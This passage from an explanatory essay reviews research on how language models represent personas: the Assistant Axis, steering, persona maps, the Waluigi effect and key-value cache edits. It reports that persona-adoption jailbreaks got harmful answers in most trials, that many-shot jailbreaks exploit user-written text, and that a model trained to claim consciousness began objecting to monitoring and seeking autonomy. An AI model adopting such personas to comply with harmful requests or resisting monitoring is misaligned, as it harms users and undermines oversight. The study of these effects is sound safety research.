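|---|---|---|---|
| Components for 70% of variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Ends of the first component | bohemian to engineer | wanderer to evaluator | ghost to tutor |
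| Ends of the second component | informal to systematic | collective to individual | collective to individual |

The first component is very similar in all three models. Fantastical or unconventional characters lie at one end, and roles that resemble an AI assistant's work, such as reviewer and consultant, lie at the other. Lu and colleagues compared how strongly each role pointed along this component in different models and found a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. The later components are less similar. In Qwen and Llama, the second runs from collectives such as a swarm or hive to individuals such as a teenager, but Gemma's second component is different, and its third has almost nothing in common with theirs.

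They then located the default assistant on this map. On a scale where the two most extreme roles stand at 0 and 1, it lay only 0.03 from one end of the first component. On each of the next nine, it lay between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the midpoint. The default assistant is therefore extreme on the first component but more average on the other nine. The roles closest to it included generalist, interpreter and synthesizer.

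The method might exaggerate this result. The PCA included the "somewhat" vectors, so part of the first component could reflect whether the model's answers disclosed that it was an AI. But Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the roles with 240 character traits. They computed each trait's vector as the difference between answers that showed the trait and answers that avoided it. The first component ran from traits that developers usually want, such as calm and conscientious, to traits they discourage, such as flippant and bitter.

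### The Assistant Axis

To measure how assistant-like a model's activations are, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of means:

a = v(default) − average of v(role) over all fully played roles.

The assistant axis is the direction from the average role-played character to the default assistant. *The Assistant Axis* compares it with the first principal component using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model and above 0.60 at all layers. A cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so the two directions are closely related but not interchangeable. Beckmann and Butlin use the name "assistant axis" for the first component itself, which can cause confusion.

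Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means because the first component does not always measure resemblance to the assistant. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of their three models, the default assistant did not lie at either end of that component. But subtracting one average from another always produces some direction, whether or not the model uses it. The evidence that this direction matters comes from changing it and observing what the model writes.

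### Does moving along the axis change the character?

Lu and colleagues steered each model by adding a multiple of the axis to the residual stream at a middle layer, for every token:

h′ = h + α · s · a / |a|.

Here s is the average length of the residual stream vector at that layer. A positive strength α pushes the model toward the default assistant.

One test used 50 roles near the assistant end of the axis, such as lawyer, researcher and debugger. Unsteered models usually play these roles while still describing themselves as an AI. Each prompt assigned a role and then asked a question such as "Who are you?" or "Where did you come from?", and a judge model classified the answer's point of view.

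All three models gave up the AI identity more often when steered away from the assistant. When Qwen was given the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it, but under steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, the steered model called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Gemma rarely claimed to be human and usually invented a nonhuman identity instead. Llama was the most likely to take on another persona, and its personas were split about evenly between human and nonhuman.

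Stronger steering often made the models mystical or theatrical, whatever their assigned role. Gemma, as a judge, wrote "I am the gavel". Llama, as a planner, gave its name as Ethan Thompson without steering and Ka'zion with it. Anthropic suggests there may be some shared behaviour at the extreme of "average role-playing". This would make sense because the far end of the axis is the average of all the fully played roles, so a large push could exaggerate whatever the ghosts, bards and oracles have in common.

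The other test used 1,100 prompts that paired a harmful request with instructions to adopt a persona likely to comply with it. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without the persona. Steering toward the assistant significantly reduced harmful answers. The steered models usually still engaged with the question but gave harmless advice. For example, when Llama was asked as an eco-extremist how to disrupt a business, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators with it. Steering away from the assistant made harmful answers slightly more common.

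These results show that pushing a model's activations along the axis affects which character appears. The whole assistant may not be stored there, since a direction could control how readily a model takes on a new role while the content of the old and new roles is encoded elsewhere.

### Was the axis there before post-training?

If post-training created the assistant from nothing, the axis should mean little in a base model. Lu and colleagues took the axes from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used them to steer the corresponding base models. They gave the base models openings to complete, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", and generated 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength.

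Pushing the models toward the assistant persona produced more speakers in supportive and professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. It also increased mentions of agreeable traits such as kindness. Gemma's text described less outgoing and less anxious speakers, whereas Llama's mentioned creativity and curiosity less often.

Lu and colleagues also ran the base version of Gemma on the role-play answers that the post-trained version had written, then repeated the PCA. The first three components closely matched those of the post-trained model, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters in a similar way, but since it only processed text from the other model, it doesn't show that it would write them similarly.

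Together, the two tests suggest that post-training built the assistant partly on helpful human characters that the network had already learned, and later added other associations, such as being an AI. This agrees with the finding in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that directions for character traits form early in pre-training.

### How a role differs from the assistant across layers

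A role vector from the middle layer doesn't show how a role develops as a token passes through the network. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines this development in Gemma 3 4B, a small 34-layer model, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds an activation vector from a few directions chosen from a large dictionary, in this case about 65,000. Each direction is called a feature, and many features correspond to a recognisable concept or behaviour.

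One study compared the default assistant with four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote. It filtered out features that were rare, tied to the exact wording of the prompt or equally active everywhere. Of the remaining features, the assistant and all four roles shared 24 at layer 9, 20 at layer 17 and only 9 at layer 22. Features for a role's manner of speaking mostly appeared by layer 17, while those for its subject matter, such as teaching or dogs, were most common at layer 22.

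The assigned roles kept many of the assistant's features. A feature that makes the model validate a user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every role, including the dog. Another, which represents Gemma as a language model made by Google, was active in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the role. Story characters had almost none of these later assistant features. Danilov and colleagues conclude that an assigned role is built on top of the assistant and doesn't replace it.

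This seems to conflict with the report by Marks and colleagues that models use largely the same features for the assistant and for characters in stories. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Danilov and colleagues removed features that were equally active in all settings, which are the ones the assistant and story characters would be most likely to share. Their study also used only four roles and only emotionally charged messages, although they confirmed the main findings in an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

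Steering experiments fit the idea that a model's persona forms before the final layers. Beckmann and Butlin cite studies in which steering along persona directions worked best in a narrow band of central layers and had almost no effect in late ones. They infer that these directions help determine which later computations the network performs. If a persona affected only wording, steering in the late layers, just before the network outputs a word, should also work.

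### How much does the map leave out?

Persona components explained a minority of the variance in activations, between 19% and 34% depending on the model, when Lu and colleagues measured 18,777 assistant replies from a public collection of chats. The rest probably relates to the content and syntax of the replies. For example, explaining tax law and explaining football require different activations even if the assistant's character is the same.

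The components also depend on which roles the researchers choose. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the same 240 questions with 75 social roles at five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to figures such as the president of the World Bank. With these roles, the first component ran from individuals to large institutions. It explained 53% of the variance in Qwen3-8B and 46% in Qwen3-32B, which Lu and colleagues had also mapped. Qin and colleagues compared the direction from individual to institution with the Assistant Axis in two 8-billion-parameter models and found cosine similarities of only 0.23 and 0.35.

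Resemblance to the assistant is the main difference among the 275 roles on Lu and colleagues' list, which includes many roles unlike the assistant, such as ghosts, and many like it, such as consultants. Research on traits also suggests that it need not be the main difference among characters in general. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) applied PCA to 385 trait directions and found that the first component, with 37% of the variance, concerned intellectual refinement and competence, and the second, with 22%, concerned interpersonal warmth.

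A role vector is an average over many thousands of tokens, so it can't show changes within a reply, and it mixes the character with the words that character tends to use. A pirate's vector might partly reflect nautical vocabulary. To check for this, Qin and colleagues had models process identical text after different role prompts. The roles still fell in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.93 in Qwen and 0.96 in Llama, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the order.

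But the role's influence became much weaker once the shared text began. In a related experiment, Qin and colleagues controlled for emotional tone and formality. In Qwen, the role's level explained 94% of the remaining variation at the end of the role prompt but only 4% during the shared text. In Llama, that share fell from 74% to 15%. Much of a role vector's distinctiveness may therefore come from the model writing in character, which keeps adding evidence of that character to the context.

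The direction also varies between languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the original roles and 50 of the questions. In English, this smaller sample closely reproduced the published axis, with a cosine similarity of 0.964. In the other languages, similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, an angle of about 68 degrees. Noise doesn't seem to explain the low Swahili figure, since two separate attempts to build the axis in Swahili gave results with a similarity of 0.886.

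Similarity to English tended to be higher for languages more common on the web, though Chinese was an exception at 0.62. In less common languages, the default assistant also lay closer to the role-playing end of the English axis. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and nobody checked the translations, so errors in them could account for some of the difference. Even so, these results make it hard to treat the English axis as a single assistant direction for the whole model. There is also separate doubt about whether a direction keeps its meaning as a conversation develops.

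Lu and colleagues acknowledge that no straight line is likely to fully capture the assistant persona, and that some of it may be encoded in the weights without appearing in the activations. They studied only open, non-reasoning models, none of which were frontier models.

### Separate regions or a continuum?

Because activations vary from token to token, Beckmann and Butlin ask whether persona space is divided into regions. They use "persona" more narrowly than most writers, to mean a stable profile of values and behaviour that people can recognise in another conversation. They hypothesise that each persona in this sense occupies a discrete region, or basin of attraction. Models would tend to end up in such a region and stay there, and while there they would behave in a characteristic way across unrelated topics. Small movements inside a region would be like changes of mood, while crossing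 its border would be a change of character. The alternative is that persona space is a continuum in which characters blend into one another and any border is arbitrary.

Beckmann and Butlin care about this because they want to know what, if anything, in a language model might count as a mind. In one of their proposals, all conversations in which a model occupies the same region express one mind, which only works if regions have real borders. In another, a mind ends when a conversation leaves its region. They think this second proposal might work with some other criterion, whereas *This Is So Claude!* (2026) holds that both proposals need regions to be sufficiently discrete and stable.

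They consider three candidate regions and are most confident about the default assistant. Developers post-train models to behave this way, and conversational pressure is usually needed to move them elsewhere. That fits a basin, but also a continuum with the assistant as its most common point. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the axis depends more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position, which is some evidence against stickiness.

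The second candidate is the malicious persona that appears after training on insecure code. Training on bad medical advice and training on dangerous advice about extreme sports shifted models in highly correlated directions, which suggests that different training data lead to the same persona. Another study found that once a conversation had brought out this persona, it was difficult to bring the model back. This persona is better evidence for a basin than the assistant is, because models converged on it even though developers weren't aiming for it.

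The third is a character that claims to be conscious, which Chalmers named "Aura" after receiving many emails from people who believed they had met such an entity. When researchers trained a model on 600 short question-and-answer pairs in which it claimed to be conscious, it also began to express objections to monitoring and a desire for autonomy. These traits seem to occur together, but this alone doesn't show that a boundary separates this character from others.

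On this view, most characters are shallow roles without a region of their own. A model can play Charles Darwin convincingly while its internal representations of what is true stay largely intact, according to a study that Beckmann and Butlin cite. The same role can also be shallow or deep. An assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, but a model in which researchers have induced the Voldemort persona more deeply complies with them. With this distinction, the hypothesis needs fewer regions but is harder to test, because researchers can reclassify a character that doesn't behave like a basin as a shallow role.

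In a larger study, personas look more like an uneven continuum. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded activations for about 2,000 personas, including 500 literary characters, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They estimate that the personas lie on a curved surface with 15 to 23 dimensions. Professions such as teacher and doctor form dense clusters, while fictional characters and people with rare combinations of traits are more isolated.

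Xu and colleagues tested whether the curvature matters by predicting which of two personas behaves more like a third. In Llama, predictions based on distance along the surface were right 68% of the time, compared with 62% for straight-line distance and 50% for guessing. They also steered a model to points between two personas, and the intermediate characters were more coherent when the path followed the surface. If coherent characters exist all along such a path, there is no obvious gap between one persona and the next, although some parts of the map are much denser than others.

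Danilov and colleagues found a fairly sharp divide between the default assistant and assigned roles. One feature in Gemma was active in only 7.7% of samples from the default assistant but in at least 90% of samples from each of the four roles. When active, its strength was fairly similar in both cases, so the main difference was whether it was active. Suppressing this feature together with a related one made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a character instead of the character itself. Because the feature was active on only 1% to 3% of tokens, it could easily go undetected in a role vector.

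However, the related feature was active in 45% of samples for the English teacher, the role most like the assistant, and in nearly all samples for the other three roles. Danilov and colleagues therefore describe the state these features produce as "potentially graded". The switch also separates immersed role-play from the ordinary assistant, not one role from another, so it is evidence for at most one boundary.

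Maps of this kind can't settle whether the regions are basins of attraction or parts of a smooth continuum, because they show only where a model has been, not how it moves. A more direct test would steer a model to a point between two candidate regions, stop steering, and let the conversation continue on a neutral subject. If the regions are basins, the model should move into one of them, and near the border a small difference in starting point should determine which. If they are parts of a continuum, the model should stay roughly where it was or move gradually with the subject of the conversation.

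## What does each generated token do to the character?

Each sampled token joins the context and adds to the prompt's evidence about who is speaking. A word chosen by chance can therefore change which speakers remain plausible, even though the model produced the word itself.

*Janus' GPT Wrangling*, an Astral Codex Ten post about janus's experiments with GPT-3, gives the example of a story set in the Victorian era in which GPT-3 mistakenly has a character take out her cell phone. Writers of ordinary historical fiction don't make this mistake, so a text that contains it is more likely to be a dream sequence, a simulation or some odd kind of science fiction. Once the phone is in the context, GPT-3 therefore continues as if an author had put it there for a reason, and the characters start to discuss the inconsistencies in their world.

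Something similar can happen when GPT-3 gets stuck repeating a sentence. Its training data included discussions of GPT-2 that quoted such loops as examples of the older model's output, so GPT-3 sometimes ends its own loop with a remark that the text came from a language model.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how much one token can change a model's next answer. Armstrong asked 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" The model's first answer was filled in as "Yes" in one run and "No" in the other, so the two conversations differed by one token. In 20 of the 22 models, switching the first answer changed the probability of a "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 17 percentage points.

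The first answer often pushed the second in the opposite direction. In 15 models, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely for more than half of the pairs. Sometimes this is sensible, since a person who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it a hobby. But the direction also depended on the system prompt. In one small Qwen model, the second answer shifted toward the first for 12% of pairs when the prompt described a survey respondent, and for 81% when it described a helpful assistant. The same token can therefore be evidence for different things, depending on the text around it. Because Armstrong chose the first answers, the experiment doesn't show which way a model would drift if it sampled them itself.

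### Why the average does not move

We can work out where self-generated text should lead in an ideal case. Suppose the model is an exact Bayesian predictor, a single fixed persona is behind the whole text, and the software samples each token from the model's own prediction. If c is the context so far and t is the next token, Bayes' rule gives the new posterior for persona A:

p(A | c, t) = p(t | c, A) × p(A | c) / p(t | c).

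To find the average posterior after one more token, we multiply the posterior for each possible token by the probability of that token, p(t | c), and add up the results. The p(t | c) terms cancel, leaving

Σ p(t | c) × p(A | c, t) = p(A | c) × Σ p(t | c, A) = p(A | c).

The last step holds because the probabilities of all the tokens A might write next add up to one. The expected posterior after the next token therefore equals the current posterior, which makes the posterior a martingale.

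The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the law with witch trials. If the accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. This is bad reasoning because if one outcome raises the probability of guilt, the other must lower it.

In an invented example, personas A and B start with posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4. A would write token t next with probability 0.8, and B with probability 0.3. The model's predicted probability for t is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.

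| Next token | Probability | Posterior of A | Posterior of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Anything else | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The average posterior of A is 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as before, but the posterior changes within each run. If the same choice comes up again, A's posterior after two tokens is 0.91, 0.53 or 0.11, and the average is still 0.6. As long as the two personas keep writing differently, every run eventually settles on one of them, with 60% of runs ending at A and 40% at B. Generating text therefore commits the model to one character at random, with the same probabilities it started with.

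This also limits how often an unlikely character can take over. If a persona starts with posterior probability p, the chance that its posterior ever reaches q is at most p/q, however long the text runs. A persona that starts at 5% will reach 95% in at most about 5.3% of runs.

Part of the result holds for any model, Bayesian or not. If tokens are sampled from the model's own predictions, the probability that a story's narrator will turn out to be lying, taken over all the endings the model might write, stays the same on average as the story grows. The Bayesian assumptions add that the mix of characters in the model's current predictions matches the mix across its finished stories. Real models can break this second part in several ways.

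### Temperature and lock-in

Many applications adjust the model's predictions before sampling from them, using a setting called temperature, T. It raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one favours the more likely tokens, and a higher one makes unlikely tokens more likely.

In the invented example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of t from 0.60 to 0.69, because 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. The average posterior of A then rises from 0.6 to about 0.65. A temperature of 2 lowers the average posterior to about 0.58. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the likelier token, so the posterior of A rises to 0.8, then 0.91, then 0.97, and no token shifts it toward B.

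Sampling at a low temperature can favour a character whose next word is easy to predict over a more probable one whose next word is less predictable. In this example, t is the likelier token whenever A's posterior is above 0.4, because A writes t more reliably than B avoids it. If A started at 0.45, behind B, always picking the likelier token would still lead to A.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a related pattern in a real model. They had the base version of Llama 3.1 70B continue passages of web text at different temperatures and tracked the entropy of its predictions, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as the probabilities spread out. As the text grew, entropy stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1, fell at low temperatures, and rose at high ones. The fall at low temperatures is what lock-in would look like, but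 entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, not about the speaker, and repetitive text would also lower it.

They also tested the effect of single tokens. After adding one token to a fixed context, they compared its surprise S (how improbable the model had considered it) with the entropy H of the prediction it came from. The change in entropy roughly followed

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β.

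When the software samples at a temperature of 1, the average surprise of a token equals the entropy by definition, so entropy should stay level on average if β is zero. β was close to zero in the base model but strongly negative at the start of a chat reply from the post-trained model. The post-trained model became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected, so its predictions can narrow without a low temperature. The chat result covers only the first token of replies to 20 prompts, so it doesn't show how long the narrowing continues.

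In an older, clearer example of the effect of post-training, janus asked two versions of GPT-3 for a random number at the same temperature. The older version gave varied answers, while InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, almost always answered 63.

A post-trained model may also have made much of its choice before it writes anything. Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies to each of eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food", and the post-trained Llama chose the same topic much more often than the base model did. They then started the reply with words such as "Haggis is". Over roughly the next 300 tokens, the post-trained model was less certain than when the same words answered a request to describe haggis. The base model was more certain after the open-ended prompt, presumably because the opening words settled a choice that was still open. The first sampled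 words therefore affect the choice of topic more in the base model than in the post-trained model, where the prompt has already mostly determined it.

### Text that someone else wrote

The average also moves when someone other than the model writes the tokens. If a person who writes like B supplies the next token in the invented example, t appears with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the average posterior of A drops from 0.6 to 0.45. If the person deliberately avoids t every time, the posterior of A falls to 0.3 after one token and 0.11 after two. Many-shot jailbreaks exploit this, since the user writes all the examples. In an ordinary chat, the user's messages can push the character steadily in one direction without anyone intending it.

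The account so far treats all text in the context alike, whoever wrote it, which seems roughly right for base models but not for post-trained ones. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave five post-trained models their own and one another's replies to the same 20 prompts, and every model's predictions had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's. Base Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference between replies by its post-trained version and replies by other models. The effect was nearly absent in post-trained models with about 2 billion parameters and strongest in those with about 70 billion.

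Entropy also depended on the persona. When the post-trained Llama wrote text in one role and read it under a system prompt for another, entropy was higher than when the roles matched. It was lowest when both roles were the default assistant. A reply that fits the current character therefore narrows what comes next more than a reply from a different character does. Experiments with inserted text, such as Armstrong's, may not measure quite the same effect that the model's own text would have.

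### Small errors over long texts

Real models are not exact Bayesian predictors, and their errors become part of the context. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested how far models depart from the ideal when they generate their own data. They showed each model 50 tosses of a biased coin and had it continue the sequence many times. Across these continuations, a Bayesian predictor would on average produce heads as often at the hundredth generated toss as at the first.

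Over 25 generated tosses, most models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3, stayed close to the Bayesian reference. GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 tosses, more results fell outside the expected range. In a harder version that used numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 departed clearly from the reference within 50 generated numbers. Falck and colleagues call such departures "introspective hallucination" because the model's predictions change on average even though it has received no new information.

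They explain the effect of length with the same calculation as in Greenblatt's example of the token that never occurs in training text. If a model has a probability p of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one error in m steps is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one error is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. An error matters more if the model doesn't recover from it. As in the Victorian phone example, the model may not recover, because the text that follows tends to make sense of the mistake instead of correcting it.

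Errors alone don't necessarily produce drift toward a particular character. Errors that favour no persona will send different runs in different directions, and only a consistent bias will move the average. The evidence is also indirect, because Falck and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, on data whose order carries no information, whereas the order of events matters in a conversation or a story.

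He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a consistent bias in more natural text. They had six models reason in writing about forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. A second model read the reasoning and estimated, at each step, how strongly it supported a given answer. He and colleagues then fitted the line

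change in belief = M × initial belief + constant.

If beliefs follow the martingale rule, M is zero. A positive M means that a model that starts out leaning toward an answer tends to lean further toward it. M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject in which a single model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. With an M of 0.10, two runs whose beliefs start 0.5 apart move another 0.05 apart on average with each step of reasoning.

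This suggests that models become more committed to their early statements than the evidence justifies. But the scores reflect expressed confidence, so a writer who opens cautiously and finishes firmly would produce a positive M without having changed their mind. A belief about whether a paper deserves acceptance is also very different from a persona.

The effect may also depend on whether anything new enters the context. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the same score to reasoning models searching for the best biochemical candidates as data came in. It found no entrenchment, and the models seemed to overwrite most of their initial belief at the first update. Outside data may prevent a commitment that would build up if a model had only its own reasoning to go on, though the difference in tasks could also explain the result.

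### Characters who change

The derivation assumed that one fixed persona writes the whole text, but characters in stories change. Suppose that in each chapter, 1% of the loyal characters in a genre turn traitor and never reform. After 50 chapters, about 61% are still loyal. A model that had learned this pattern perfectly would make its own characters turn traitor at the same rate.

The model would be predicting correctly, and the chance that a given character turns by chapter 50 would stay the same on average as the story unfolded, but the character's behaviour would drift in a clear direction. How much of this carries over to an assistant depends on what the model learned about assistants. If post-training includes thousands of conversations in which the assistant behaves the same way from start to finish, the model should be less likely to predict that the assistant will change.

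### The Waluigi effect

The Waluigi effect, an argument that became popular in 2023, predicts that a well-behaved character will tend to turn into its opposite. It is named after Waluigi, the rival of Nintendo's hero Luigi. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that training a model to have a desirable trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Only the second, which the post calls the "Waluigi Collapse Conjecture", concerns generated tokens. Under this conjecture, the opposite characters are attractors, so a conversation that reaches one tends to stay there.

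The argument for it is that a polite character is always polite, but a rude character who is hiding it can also be polite for a long time. Polite replies are therefore weak evidence against the hidden character, while a single insult rules out the polite one. According to this argument, every reply carries some chance of an insult, so a long enough conversation will produce one, and the polite character cannot return after that.

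Critics answered with the rule that the expected posterior equals the prior. Suppose Luigi always writes the letter A, Waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. Every A doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, so his probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, and after ten As it is 1,024/1,025. The chance that the next letter is B falls from 25% to about 0.05%. Over an endless conversation, the probability of ever seeing a B is 50%, the same as the initial probability that the character was Waluigi. The asymmetry is real, since a single B rules out Luigi completely, but on average his many small gains exactly balance that rare loss.

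A more careful villain might behave exactly like Luigi until some cue appears. Polite replies would then be no evidence against him, so his posterior probability would not fall. Still, in the ideal case, the chance that he ever reveals himself cannot exceed his starting probability.

Defenders of the conjecture replied that a model's memory is limited. Suppose it holds only the last ten letters, and that Waluigi writes nothing but B once he has revealed himself. Luigi's posterior then never rises above 1,024/1,025, because older letters drop out of memory. The chance of a B stays at 1 in 2,050 for every letter, so a switch is certain with enough letters. The conjecture's conclusion then holds, but the size of the effect depends heavily on memory length. If the memory holds 20 letters, the chance per letter falls to about 1 in 2.1 million.

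Current models have context windows of many thousands of tokens, so forgetting should matter little if they use all of that evidence well. But they may underweight small hints, because many small hints are harder to track than one large one, and a model that does this would behave as if its memory were shorter. The conjecture's proposer accepted much of this criticism and agreed that collapse is not inevitable. A conversation can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

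The claim that a persona cannot change back is also doubtful. Fiction has plenty of gruff characters who turn out to be kind. Some users who got one harmful answer out of ChatGPT in 2023 found that it behaved normally again at the next request, though others pointed to the Bing chatbot, which seemed to stay hostile once it had become hostile. Both are anecdotes, and in both the user wrote part of the text, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the model's own tokens.

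*thoughts on the waluigi effect* adds that many characters have no single opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist, an atheist, a nihilist or a scientist. A model that stops playing the preacher could switch to any of these characters, or to something unrelated.

The only part of the conjecture that may still hold is that good characters turn bad in stories more often than bad ones turn good, and that models have learned this. Researchers could test this by having a base model continue the same openings many times at a temperature of 1, with no user taking part, and comparing how often its characters turn bad with how often similar characters do in human-written stories. If the rates matched, the model would only be reproducing a habit of storytellers. If the model's rate were higher and grew with the length of the text, accumulated prediction errors would be the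 more likely cause.

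## What carries a character from one token to the next?

A model that begins a reply as a sea captain usually ends it as one, even though its weights don't change during the conversation. The network processes each new token from the first layer up, and no computation continues between tokens. The character can therefore carry over only through the text so far and the key-value cache, which holds what the network computed while processing that text.

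The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that successive steps share little more than the transcript and the weights, and that the lasting character users seem to meet is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the cache carries far more than the transcript shows. To see who is right, we need to know how the cache and the transcript are related.

### Text and cache

Leaving out some details about normalisation and word order, the key and value of a token with residual stream vector hᵢ are

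kᵢ = W_K hᵢ and vᵢ = W_V hᵢ,

where W_K and W_V are fixed matrices of weights. A later token t, with query qₜ, receives the weighted sum

Σ αₜᵢ vᵢ, with αₜᵢ proportional to exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d).

The attention weights αₜᵢ add up to one, and d is the length of a key. Earlier tokens affect the new token only through these weighted sums, so the model gets its information about earlier text from the cache.

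*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) points out that the cache can be reconstructed from the residual stream, so it holds no additional information. The residual stream depends only on the text and the weights. A company can therefore delete the cache and rebuild it by running the transcript through the same model. According to Beckmann and Butlin, this is standard practice when a conversation moves to another server, because storing and sending the cache is expensive. The rebuilt cache differs from the original only by small rounding errors.

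In ordinary use, then, the text determines the cache. But the cache also contains the network's interpretation of the text, which may not be visible in the words. When asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. If the same model rebuilt the cache after "His hunger", it would recover this plan. A different model would have to form its own plan from the same text, and might end the line with "habit".

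The cache can also stop matching the text when software drops the oldest entries to save memory. Later entries may already contain information from the dropped ones, and *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) notes that this information can remain in the cache after its source is gone. Rebuilding the cache from the remaining text would lose it. Researchers create a similar mismatch on purpose, changing the stored activations but not the text, to find out what the cache contributes to a character.

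### Is the character there while the user is speaking?

Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the user's questions gradually lead the model to become Aura, the character that claims to be conscious. In the first, they compared a normal run with one in which they limited how far the model's activations could move from the default assistant along the Assistant Axis. They applied this limit only while the model was writing.

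The two runs moved apart during the model's replies, as expected, but stayed almost identical during the user's messages, so the activations there barely depended on which persona had been answering. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the network uses the axis to represent the user during the user's turns, and that the model's own persona is active only while it writes.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this. It describes directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that represent emotions such as calm and desperation. These directions mostly represented the current speaker's emotion, while a second set, nearly at right angles to the first, represented the other speaker's. The model could therefore still represent the assistant's character during the user's turn, in a direction that the Assistant Axis doesn't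 measure.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that represents a character's emotion at every token, even when the character hides it or talks about something else. They trained a classifier on such dialogues, and it identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue (chance is 7%). On ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotion. They concluded that if a lasting emotional state exists, the network either encodes it in a more complicated way or keeps it in the keys and values, where attention can retrieve it when needed.

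The last token before a reply may be one place where this retrieval happens. In a test with eight prompts, the emotions represented at that token correlated at 0.87 with those in the reply. The correlation was 0.59 for the emotions represented at the end of the user's message.

### Editing what the network stored

In their second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin tested whether the model recovers its persona from the cache. They ran Qwen over a conversation in which it had already become Aura. In layers 32 to 47, they shifted the cache entries for the assistant's past words toward the default assistant by about 15%. They left the text of the conversation unchanged.

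They then asked the model who it was, ten times with each version of the cache. It always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original cache and a "language model" with the edited one. They also asked 12 questions about experience, morality and safety, and had a judge model score the answers from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully Aura). The average score was 5.5 with the original cache and 2.1 with the edited one.

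The attention formula shows why one edit can have a lasting effect. Suppose the edit adds the same vector δ to hᵢ for every past assistant token. Each of their values then changes by W_V δ, and a later token receives an extra

A · W_V δ,

where A is the total attention it pays to the edited tokens. If 40% of its attention goes to past replies, it receives 40% of the change, and the next token receives a similar amount again. (The edit also changes the keys, which can alter the attention weights.) Changing the past once therefore works much like steering every future token, for as long as later tokens keep attending to it.

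For the same reason, the experiment is better evidence that stored activations can change a persona than that a model normally depends on them to maintain one. Steering toward the assistant would probably make Aura's answers more assistant-like wherever in the network it was applied. The experiment also doesn't show why the score stopped at 2.1. Aura's words were still in the conversation and may have kept some influence, or a stronger edit might have removed the rest. Beckmann and Butlin used one model and one conversation for both experiments, which they call preliminary.

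### Why a push in a late layer doesn't last

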